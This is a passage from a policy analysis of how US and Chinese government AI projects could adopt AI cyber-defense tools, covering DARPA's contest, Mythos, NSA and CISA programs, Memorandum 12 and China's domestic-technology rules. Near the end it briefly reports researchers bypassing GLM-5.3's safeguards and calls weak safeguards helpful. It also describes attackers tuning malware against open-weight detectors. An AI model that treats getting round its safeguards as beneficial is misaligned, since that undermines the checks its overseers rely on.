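The laboratory would also have to prepare its own software. OSS-CRS can search more than 1,000 open-source projects because Google's OSS-Fuzz service already has build instructions and harnesses for them. Someone would have to write both for custom classified programs. The organizers didn't provide harnesses for five of the 53 programs in the final, and they didn't score those five. The contest covered only C and Java, so code in other languages might need different tools.

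DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Organizations that run critical infrastructure were slower to use the tools. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, said in spring 2026 that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their human teams were good enough, and others wanted the tools but couldn't get permission. He called this red tape the biggest limitation so far.

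The most successful partnership, between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services, looked for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system because the devices' software came in compiled form, while the contest had used source code. Classified networks also run commercial programs without their source code, so they might need similar work.

### The contest systems and the models of 2026

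The contest systems found 25 real flaws in a few days in 2025. Less than a year later, partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to a SecurityWeek headline, Mythos found 23,000 potential flaws across 1,000 open-source projects.

This doesn't mean Mythos is hundreds of times better, because the Glasswing partners had far more code to search and weeks to search it, and a "potential" flaw may turn out to be harmless. The contest also had known answers, so its organizers could count the flaws the systems missed, whereas nobody knows how many Mythos missed in those 1,000 projects.

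Newer models have reduced how much a government needs to build itself. Most finalists combined fuzzers, analysis tools and several models, and one system had 53 components. Even at that time, Claude Code could correctly patch 33 of the 63 planted flaws when given the inputs that triggered them. The strongest models of 2026 can find real flaws on their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes this as the continuation of a trend since 2024 rather than a sudden jump.

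The contestants weren't very impressed by Mythos. Nighswander called it "very cool" but said his field had been familiar with such capabilities for a while. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits warned that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and get little useful information. Both work for companies with competing tools, but the contest systems could have a real cost advantage, since five of the seven used less than a quarter of their credit for language models.

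A fairer comparison would run a 2026 model and a contest system on the same new set of planted flaws, with the same budget. The original 63 flaws would be unsuitable if DARPA has released them as planned, because the answers may be in newer models' training data.

A state AI project can combine the two approaches. It can use the contest's testing tools to check a stronger model's findings and repairs, and it can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. It would still need to get the stronger model onto its own network.

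### The NSA's center and Cyber Command's pilots

The published mission of the NSA's AI Security Center is mostly to protect AI systems from attack, rather than to build AI tools that find and fix flaws. As NSA director, General Paul Nakasone set up the center to bring the agency's AI security work together, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

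NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the task as keeping AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This includes protecting training data and models, so the center could be very useful to a state AI project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Memorandum 11 directs officials to work through the center to help companies secure data centers and advanced AI, including through joint testing.

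The NSA's public output on frontier models in 2026 consists of statements and warnings. In September, for example, the NSA and two other agencies warned that Chinese companies were copying American models by training on their answers. The agency hasn't published how many flaws the center has found or patched. The center's most direct known link to classified networks is the expertise it gives the joint task force with Cyber Command.

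Cyber Command's first dedicated AI budget was $5 million, only slightly more than the first prize in DARPA's contest. The command's chief AI officer is responsible for both attack and defense, so some of the money may go to attack. According to Axios, he has also ruled out deploying AI with no human in the loop. A system from DARPA's contest, which rewarded working without human help, would therefore need to pause for a person's approval.

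Mythos, the flaw-finding AI with the clearest link to military networks, came from a private company. In August 2026, DiMolfetta, citing The New York Times, wrote that the NSA was experimentally using versions of it to test the defenses of US military networks. The article didn't name the networks or report what the tests had found.

### Gold Eagle, the AI clearinghouse

By summer 2026, AI was finding flaws faster than maintainers could handle them, and different organizations could easily report the same flaw. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, gave the Treasury Department 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order's text in the Federal Register requires the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the results, and prioritize repairs and patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

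The White House announced the resulting Gold Eagle Initiative on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, is one of the few participants that have publicly identified themselves.

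Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Protecting that data matters because a list of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be very valuable to an attacker. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury also hadn't requested fiscal 2027 money specifically for the clearinghouse.

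In August, CISA and the Treasury launched the software behind Gold Eagle. It takes in vulnerability reports, helps check them, removes duplicates, and passes suitable ones to the system CISA already uses to coordinate repairs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

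The White House (2026) said when it launched Gold Eagle that the program had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but gave no numbers. To judge whether the program saves time, outsiders would need to know how many reports it has confirmed and how long the repairs took. The number of incoming reports would be a poor measure, since AI can produce thousands of them.

Gold Eagle could help classified networks indirectly, because they run much of the same commercial and open-source software as everyone else, though staff would still have to transfer each patch onto the classified network. It is much less useful for custom classified software, because a laboratory couldn't send the code or a detailed flaw report to an unclassified clearinghouse, and no outside company would have a patch to offer.

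The NSA might also have reasons not to report some flaws in ordinary software. According to DiMolfetta, the agency is also testing how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese and Russian networks. If those networks share a flaw with American ones, reporting it would help protect the Chinese and Russian networks too.

The executive order deals with classified systems separately. It gave the committee that sets security rules for those systems 30 days to prioritize defending them by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", but it doesn't name a tool, a test or a target for patching speed.

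### Whether public money speeds up adoption

Public sponsorship does not appear to have sped up the Pentagon's adoption of the tools from DARPA's contest. They became available for free in August 2025, but nine months later the best-known government project was on medical devices, and it needed a new system. By contrast, the NSA was using Mythos the month Anthropic announced it, and US agencies had tested it on classified systems by June.

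This is only one comparison, and Mythos was more capable and far more famous than the contest systems. The NSA also badly wanted access to it. Agencies may be using the contest systems in secret. Still, the comparison suggests that official sponsorship matters less than having an agency that wants the tool and staff who can run it.

Winning a DARPA prize doesn't give a tool an authority to operate (ATO). DARPA paid teams to find and fix flaws, and later to do so in real projects, so the teams had little financial reason to prepare the evidence an authorizing official needs or to find an office to sponsor them. The prize money left over in March suggests that more of the same funding wouldn't have solved the problem, as do Nighswander's complaints, which were about permission rather than money.

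Sponsoring the contest may also have helped in ways nobody has measured. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the contest technical support and $350,000 in credits, and may have learned something that improved their own models. DARPA also introduced the teams to infrastructure operators, with mixed results.

Future contests could reward adoption more directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate tracks for systems that run on limited hardware and for those that use open-source models. Both would bring the tools closer to what an isolated laboratory needs. DARPA could go further by holding a final with no outside connections and paying part of the prize only when a government office regularly uses the winning system.

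## How quickly US agencies have adopted earlier security practices

AI cyber defense is too new to have much of a record in government, but agencies have decades of experience with older security measures. Multifactor login, for example, requires a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, in addition to a password. President George W. Bush ordered a common smart card for federal staff in 2004, and in 2011 the White House told agencies to use it for logging in. In 2014, none of the 47 major applications at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, required the card.

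In 2014, hackers linked to China entered the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) network with login details stolen from a contractor. By the time OPM found them in April 2015, they had copied background-check records covering 21.5 million people, including many with security clearances. The White House then gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix basic weaknesses, and their use of strong authentication rose from 42 to 72 percent that summer. The technology was already available, so the earlier delay probably had more to do with a lack of pressure than with technical limits.

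### The 2021 order and its deadlines

In December 2020, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered several agencies through an update to SolarWinds network software. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order that gave civilian agencies until November to adopt multifactor login. The order and the rules that followed it also covered three other practices:

- Central event logging means recording activity across an agency's machines and keeping the records where its security team can search them.
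- Endpoint detection is software on each computer that looks for suspicious behavior and helps staff respond.
- Zero-trust architecture checks every request, even from inside the network.

| Practice | Ordered | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | May 2021 | November 2021 | 13 agencies out of dozens had finished after a year |
| Endpoint detection | May 2021 | Ongoing | 16 of 23 agencies reported covering at least 80% of their machines by August 2023 |
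| Central event logging | August 2021 | August 2023 | 3 of 23 agencies met the deadline |
| Zero-trust architecture | January 2022 | September 2024 | 87% complete shortly before the deadline |

The login figure comes from a House hearing described in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Agencies were still working on multifactor login more than a year after the deadline. The White House's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024), an annual account to Congress, listed it among the protections on which agencies "continued to make progress" in fiscal 2023.

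The figures for logging and endpoint detection come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) found 17 of the 23 agencies at the lowest logging level, although an agency could collect many of its logs and still get that rating. GAO told 19 agencies to finish implementing the logging practices. In May 2026 it still listed all 19 recommendations as open, including those for the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Homeland Security.

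The zero trust result is the hardest to interpret, though it looks like the greatest success. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, gave the 87 percent figure at a conference without defining exactly what it measured, according to MeriTalk's *How to Track Federal Progress on Zero Trust*. The *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* aimed only for a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity".

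An agency that meets one security target can still fall short on others. GAO made no logging recommendation to the Small Business Administration, but FedScoop reported that in fiscal 2025 auditors found the agency below the federal baseline in nine of 10 security areas. The exception was incident response, where it got the top rating.

Logging is the most relevant of these practices to AI defense, because detection depends on it. By 2025, OPM had strong multifactor login for ordinary users but still wasn't sending logs to the central system its investigators search, so an AI detector connected to that system would have had little data to analyze.

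AI might also help with this problem. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that agencies found the logs expensive to store and needed AI or other advanced tools to make sense of them.

In May 2026 the White House abandoned the 2021 logging rules. The Office of Management and Budget's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) concluded that some requirements had been "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". New deadlines run from the publication of a technical guide, which was due on August 20. If the guide came out on time, agencies have until July 2027 to make the logs from 90 percent of their machines searchable, nearly four years after the original deadline for advanced logging. The use of AI to improve detection appears only at the highest level of the new scale, which has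 no deadline.

### Why some measures moved faster

Central funding seems to have helped agencies adopt zero trust. They paid for much of the work through the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for replacing old systems, according to SC Media's *Zero trust adoption almost completed by most federal agencies*. The largest agencies reached completion rates in the high 90s. But one of the three agencies that led in using the fund for zero trust reported trouble with its old systems.

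AI defense has no comparable fund. The June 2026 executive order on AI security gave officials 30 days to expand AI-enabled defensive tools for civilian systems, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets.

Shared services have a mixed record. Since 2012, the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program has supplied agencies with tools for monitoring their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that 22 of 23 agencies said the program helped reduce their exposure to known flaws and insecure settings. But 13 years after it began, 21 agencies still hadn't fully set up its network security and data protection tools. Several blamed a lack of guidance, and seven reported data errors that staff had to correct by hand. As of May 2026, GAO did not consider any of its four recommendations to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency that runs the program,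 complete.

Emergency orders produce the fastest results. After the SolarWinds discovery, CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected software immediately. Such orders work quickly because they require one action that staff can take with what they already have. An emergency order could make an agency switch on an AI defender that it had already installed and approved, but it couldn't supply the chips, the model weights or an authority to operate (ATO).

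Counting from the order also understates the adoption lag, which starts when a capability first exists. Endpoint detection products were on sale by about 2013, but agencies didn't get a government-wide order to use them until 2021, and most took about two more years to cover 80 percent of their machines. The lag was about ten years, roughly eight of them before the order. AI defense should at least avoid most of the wait for an order, since the White House ordered its expansion within two months of Anthropic announcing Mythos.

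### Three days to fix a flaw

Since November 2021, CISA has published a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Civilian agencies usually had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. They had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that CISA didn't penalize agencies that missed the deadline.

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced this system with a new directive. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the time allowed depends on four questions:

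- Can the public reach the vulnerable machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

*CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and can defer work on the least dangerous. They got 180 days to adapt their procedures, so the deadline is December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for cloud providers. It is therefore too early to tell whether agencies can keep up.

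For some flaws, agencies must also check whether an attacker got in before they installed the patch (CISA, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA gave agencies until October 29 to deal with the flaws. That was eight days after the patches came out and 12 days after the first attempted attacks, so an agency that met the deadline could already have had an intruder on its network.

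The directive doesn't apply to national security systems or certain other systems that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies operate. A CISA official told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the agency encourages everyone else to treat its directives as best practice. If an isolated AI project followed the directive, most of its machines would probably qualify for longer deadlines because the public can't reach them. Those deadlines reflect the lower risk of attack over the internet, but not the risk from an infected disk or an insider.

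CISA has lost more than a third of its staff, which could slow both the shared monitoring program and the emergency orders. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving.

Other agencies are also short of staff. In 2023, agencies told GAO that this was one of three main obstacles, along with technical problems in logging and limits on sharing threat information. The Pentagon is short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, a senior official said in November 2026, according to Vincent. AI could do some of the work of the missing staff, but people have to install it and check its results.

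### National security systems before Memorandum 12

GAO's counts cover civilian agencies and mostly unclassified systems. The 2021 order left national security systems to a separate process, which led to President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 in January 2022. The memorandum required these systems to meet or exceed the civilian standards and gave agencies 180 days to adopt multifactor login and encryption. That deadline fell in July 2022, eight months after the civilian one. Agency heads could approve exceptions.

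The 2022 memorandum also required agencies to identify their national security systems, report incidents to the NSA and list their cross-domain solutions. It let the NSA issue binding directives to other agencies, much as CISA does for civilian systems. The government hasn't published results comparable to GAO's figures, so outsiders can't tell whether classified systems adopted these measures faster or slower than civilian ones.

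The Pentagon aims for what it calls "full" zero trust by the end of fiscal 2027, according to Modisette's *A zero trust maturity check-in*. That is three years after the civilian agencies' deadline, although the Pentagon's goal is more ambitious.

### What Memorandum 12 changed

On June 12, 2026, President Trump replaced the 2022 memorandum with Memorandum 12, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). The new memorandum also revoked a 1990 directive and re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets the minimum security rules.

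The committee has four members: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government, and a deputy to the NSA director. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs it. The committee can issue directives that every agency with a national security system must follow. Those systems must at least meet civilian security standards unless the committee decides otherwise.

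Each agency must keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year. The inventory must include at least the agency's total number of systems and how many are and aren't national security systems. The memorandum also creates a working group to decide which systems at civilian agencies belong in each category. Without a reliable count, nobody can calculate what share of classified systems has a given defense, including AI.

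The rules for reporting incidents will take longer. The NSA director had 60 days to propose new standards, the committee had 60 more to adopt them, and agencies then have another 60 to update their own policies. If each step takes the full 60 days, agencies will finish on about December 9, 2026, and any intrusion before then would still fall under the old rules.

The NSA director can still issue emergency directives, including when intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack. The memorandum moves authority over routine directives to the committee, and gave it 90 days to decide which of the NSA's existing directives to keep. The change could give agencies a single set of rules, but the four-member committee may act more slowly than the director alone.

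The NSA also can't examine or monitor another agency's system without telling that agency's chief information officer. It provides security services only on request, and the White House budget office oversees compliance at civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. An NSA team could therefore offer an AI defense tool to the Energy Department's laboratories, but couldn't install it there secretly. In an emergency, the NSA's director could order the department to act.

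Memorandum 12 requires the NSA director to develop government-wide measures of how well agencies defend these systems, but it sets no deadline for adopting AI defenses. One measure could be the number of days between a defensive model's release and its first use on each network, though the results would probably be secret.

### GAO's findings on Pentagon AI oversight

To use AI defenses widely, the Pentagon also needs people who can judge whether the AI is safe. Its Responsible AI program exists partly for this purpose. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the program is meant to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. In February 2026 the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI.

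*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions that month. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the program didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, the office's records showed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan as incomplete.

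GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon about one AI system each. The Marine Corps replied that Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents in four cases said none of the system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and respondents in three cases didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. Ten cases are too few to represent the whole department.

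Weak oversight could slow or speed up adoption. An authorizing official who has no way to test an AI defender on a classified network may refuse to approve it. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first, and an official under that pressure might approve a tool without enough testing. This would shorten the adoption lag, but it could also give a poorly understood model permission to disconnect machines.

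### How well the record predicts an AI project

Private companies also miss security targets. Organizations across industry fully repaired only 26 percent of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to the security vendor Tenable, which cites Verizon's annual breach report. Federal delays alone therefore don't show that a state AI project would fall behind a private one.

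An elite project might also do much better than the average agency. It could have generous funding and a few thousand new, nearly identical servers, while a typical department has offices across the country and decades-old software. Installing one detector on one cluster is a much smaller job than collecting logs from an entire department.

Two examples suggest caution, though. The NSA has more security expertise than almost any other agency, yet three years after Edward Snowden's leak it hadn't finished the security measures it planned in response. The Energy Department, which might host such a project, was among the 19 agencies with an open GAO recommendation on logging in May 2026. GAO keeps a recommendation open until an agency supplies enough evidence that it has acted on it, so the department may have done more than this suggests. The finding also doesn't cover the department's classified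 networks.

Security chores also differ from tools that staff want. Multifactor login makes work slightly harder, and few people notice good logs until something goes wrong. AI can make work easier, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of it between 2023 and 2024. But much of that use is unrelated to defense, and the doubling started from a small base.

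The record is probably most useful for predicting how quickly a project can adopt each part of an AI defense. A project can install a model quickly if its leaders want one and have the money. Connecting that model to complete logs is closer to the task that 20 of 23 agencies failed to finish on time. A project could avoid most of this delay by building logging into a new cluster from the start, but if it takes over an existing laboratory, it would inherit any gaps in that laboratory's logging.

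## China's rules on domestic technology in sensitive state systems

American officials mostly ask whether a security tool is safe to run, while Chinese officials also ask where it came from. For a state AI project in China, almost everything in its AI defense would have to be Chinese, including the model, the chips and the vendor.

### Separate schemes for secret and ordinary networks

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, sorts secrets into three levels, usually translated as top secret, highly secret and secret. Computer systems that hold these secrets have their own protection scheme, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. A system must pass an official inspection before anyone uses it, and its owner must assess the risks regularly afterward. The law bans connecting a classified computer to the internet.

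The law is public, but the technical standards for the scheme are restricted. Outsiders know that a system with an AI defender would need to pass an inspection, but not what inspectors would test, how long the inspection would take, or whether each new model version would need another one. Such details account for much of the approval delay in the United States.

Other networks come under the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS), which the Ministry of Public Security runs. It has five levels, based on how much harm an attack or failure could do. Level 3 covers systems whose failure could seriously harm public order or do some harm to national security. The operator of a Level 3 system must register it with the police and have a licensed assessor test it every year.

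The main MLPS standards are public. Level 3 operators must test patches before installing them, which delays repairs but could prevent outages like the NSA's. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, so an AI detector should have data to analyze. Some operators may not comply, however, as most American agencies missed the deadline for their own logging rules.

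A government laboratory would probably have to follow the state-secrets scheme for its research network and MLPS for its ordinary office systems. A state-directed company might have to follow only MLPS until officials classified its work, and it could then have to move that work to a new network.

### Xinchuang, the approved lists and Document 79

Xinchuang, short for "information technology application innovation" in Chinese, is a program to replace foreign chips, operating systems, databases and office software with Chinese ones. Chen (2025), in a report for the brokerage Dongguan Securities, describes the rollout order as "2+8+N": first the Communist Party and the government, then eight industries such as finance and telecommunications, then everyone else.

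Party and government offices at city level and above switched to domestic technology between 2020 and 2022, according to another brokerage report, *央国企信创有望加速，信创迎来 2.0 阶段* (Miao, 2024). The program then expanded to county offices and more industries, but tight government budgets slowed it.

Two state testing centers decide which products count as "secure and reliable". Their first joint list, published in December 2023, contained 18 processors, six operating systems and 11 databases. Party and government offices down to township level must specify approved processors and operating systems when they buy computers. The list includes processors from Huawei, Phytium and Loongson, but none from Intel or AMD, and not Windows.

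That list didn't cover the specialized chips that run large AI models. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that officials had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon to a government procurement list for the first time.

The best-known rule for state companies is a secret 2022 directive called Document 79. Lin (2024) reported in *China Intensifies Push to ‘Delete America’ From Its Technology* that it requires state companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign software by 2027. Senior officials and executives could read the order but not copy it. The companies must also report their progress every quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China wants to rid itself of Western tech by 2027*.

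A public document has the same number and year as the order that Lin described. The *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises* (2022), from SASAC, the body that supervises state companies, is mostly about profits, efficiency and innovation, and it doesn't mention removing foreign software. The order could be an unpublished version of this notice or a separate document.

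Chinese analysts take the 2027 target seriously. Miao expected state companies to replace all their foreign products by then, but in April 2025 Chen found that databases and operating systems were still far from the target. Brokerages have an interest in making the remaining market look large. Even so, many state companies seem likely to still have some foreign software after the deadline.

### An AI defense tool's path through the rules

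Suppose a Chinese government laboratory wants an AI tool that reads the logs on a secret network and searches its custom software for flaws.

The laboratory can't use the leading American models because Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer them in China. A Chinese open-weight model would be the obvious choice. Government guidelines from October 2025 tell agencies to keep state secrets out of AI models that aren't meant for classified data. They also warn that a model could reveal a secret by combining harmless pieces of information, a problem American agencies also face with compartmented information. The laboratory would therefore need its own copy of the model inside the classified network.

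The chips would probably have to be Chinese as well. In late 2025 the government told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), which cites two unnamed sources. Centers less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a trade policy database, listed the measure as in force with no end date.

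This affects which models the laboratory can run. A server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips has 512 gigabytes of memory, less than half as much as the Nvidia servers in Microsoft's classified clouds have. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on one Huawei server, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, would need at least six.

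The operating system would probably be Kylin or UnionTech's UOS. Both are based on Linux, which most AI software already runs on, so the operating system should cause less trouble than the chips. Developers write much of that software for Nvidia hardware first, so engineers may have to adapt and retest it for Huawei's chips each time a new model comes out.

Finally, the tool's vendor would have to be Chinese. In January 2026 the authorities told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms because it might send confidential data abroad, according to Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). The firms included Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* adds CrowdStrike. Bloomberg News saw the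 directive, which told organizations to find these products and replace them by mid-2026. It is unclear how many companies received it. Classified laboratories may have dropped such products long before.

| Rule | Main requirement | How outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|
| Law on Guarding State Secrets | Inspection before use and no internet connection | Public text |
| Technical standards for secret networks | Detailed safeguards at each level | Restricted text |
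| MLPS | Registration and testing of other networks | Public law and standards |
| Approved product lists | Listed processors and operating systems in government offices | Public lists and buying rules |
| Document 79 | No foreign software in state companies by 2027 | Press reports |
| Guidance on AI chips | Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centers | Two unnamed sources |
| Notice on security software | No products from certain US and Israeli firms after mid-2026 | Press reports, including one from Bloomberg, which saw the directive |

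If the laboratory chose Chinese products for all four parts, it would avoid a dispute like the one that ended the Pentagon's use of Claude, but it would still have to transfer everything across the air gap and pass the inspection.

### What the government and military do with domestic models

Local governments adopted DeepSeek's open-weight models within weeks of its R1 model's release in January 2025. Shenzhen's Futian district, for example, announced 70 AI "employees" that February to help with tasks such as drafting and checking documents.

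China's military is also interested in domestic AI models. In October 2025, Reuters reported that a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. The tenders show what military units wanted to buy, but not whether the products were delivered or work.

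The clearest examples of security work come from companies. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with universities and security firms, including Qi An Xin and Venustech, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Both firms sell to government agencies. The tests found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. These firms could now build the model into products for secret networks, but the tests covered widely used software and don't show that they have.

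Since 2021, companies that supply software in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. State defenders could use these reports to protect their networks before a patch is ready. But China's intelligence services, like the NSA, might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it in attacks.

There is very little public evidence about the secret networks themselves. Outsiders can read the law, some tenders and vendor announcements, but no independent auditor publishes reports on these networks as the GAO does on American agencies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long China takes to install an AI defense on one of these networks, or whether any is in daily use.

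### How far Chinese models trail

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese open-weight models about half a year behind the closed American ones at hacking tasks, which also test how well a model can find flaws for a defender. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind. Open-weight models from early and mid-2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI, a US government testing center, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

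Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was still six to seven months behind. The estimate combines several security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8 percent, but it did worse than Western models on some other tests.

A half-year lag can make a big difference on hard tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A defender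 using Kimi K3 might therefore dismiss a flaw as harmless when a stronger model could exploit it.

Open-weight models partly make up for this because no vendor can withhold or withdraw them. GLM-5.3 is also unlikely to refuse much security work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and present this as a danger, but weak safeguards would have helped the investigators at Hugging Face whose requests American models refused.

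If a Chinese laboratory installed an open-weight model 30 days after its release, and the model was 200 days behind the American frontier when it came out, the laboratory's defenders would be 230 days behind. An American network that installed a frontier model in 35 days, as Microsoft's classified clouds did with GPT-5.2, would be 35 days behind. One that spent a year getting approval for its tool would be further behind than the Chinese laboratory. The 30 days is a guess, and a slow inspection could easily reverse that last comparison.

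An open-weight defensive model also has a weakness that a closed one doesn't, because attackers can download the same model and test their malware against it. Without any access to the laboratory, they can give the model fake logs and keep changing the malware until the model no longer detects it. The laboratory could make this testing less useful by fine-tuning its copy on its own logs and keeping the new weights secret.

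### What Kimi K3.1 Pro lost

In October 2026 Moonshot deliberately made its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming skills, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that pushed the limits of AI hacking.

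On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, while a similar unreleased version without the measures to reduce its hacking skills scored 90.5 percent. The released model therefore failed twice as often (19 percent versus 9.5 percent), and it would miss twice as many flaws in a defender's work if that work were just like the test. It still did much better than its predecessor, which scored 33 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

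The loss in performance probably varies between defensive jobs. Writing a patch depends heavily on general programming, so the model may be almost as good at it as before. Finding and confirming a flaw is closer to what the test measures. Detection could suffer without the test showing it, because a model trained on little material about attackers' tools may miss their traces in a log. Moonshot could settle much of this by testing both versions on patching and log analysis and publishing the scores.

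A state laboratory could make up for the loss by fine-tuning the model on attack data, which a government with its own hackers has plenty of, or by using GLM-5.3 instead. Z.ai held back that model's weights for only two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. Hospitals and small companies are less able to retrain a model, so Moonshot's change probably hurts ordinary defenders more than the state. Rival governments can also restore the missing skills, so the change does little to protect a state laboratory from the attackers it has most reason to fear.

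The government is also trying to keep hacking tools inside China. Baptista reported that draft export controls, proposed in October and open for public comment, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find flaws. Chinese defenders could keep using these tools under such rules, but developers might become more reluctant to publish powerful open weights. The state could probably still get the weights privately from a Chinese developer.

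### Foreign footholds and untested replacements

Chinese officials have reasons to distrust foreign technology. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described how the NSA intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance tools in it. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. The ministry, which has an obvious interest in making this accusation, said the operation began with flaws in a foreign brand of phone.

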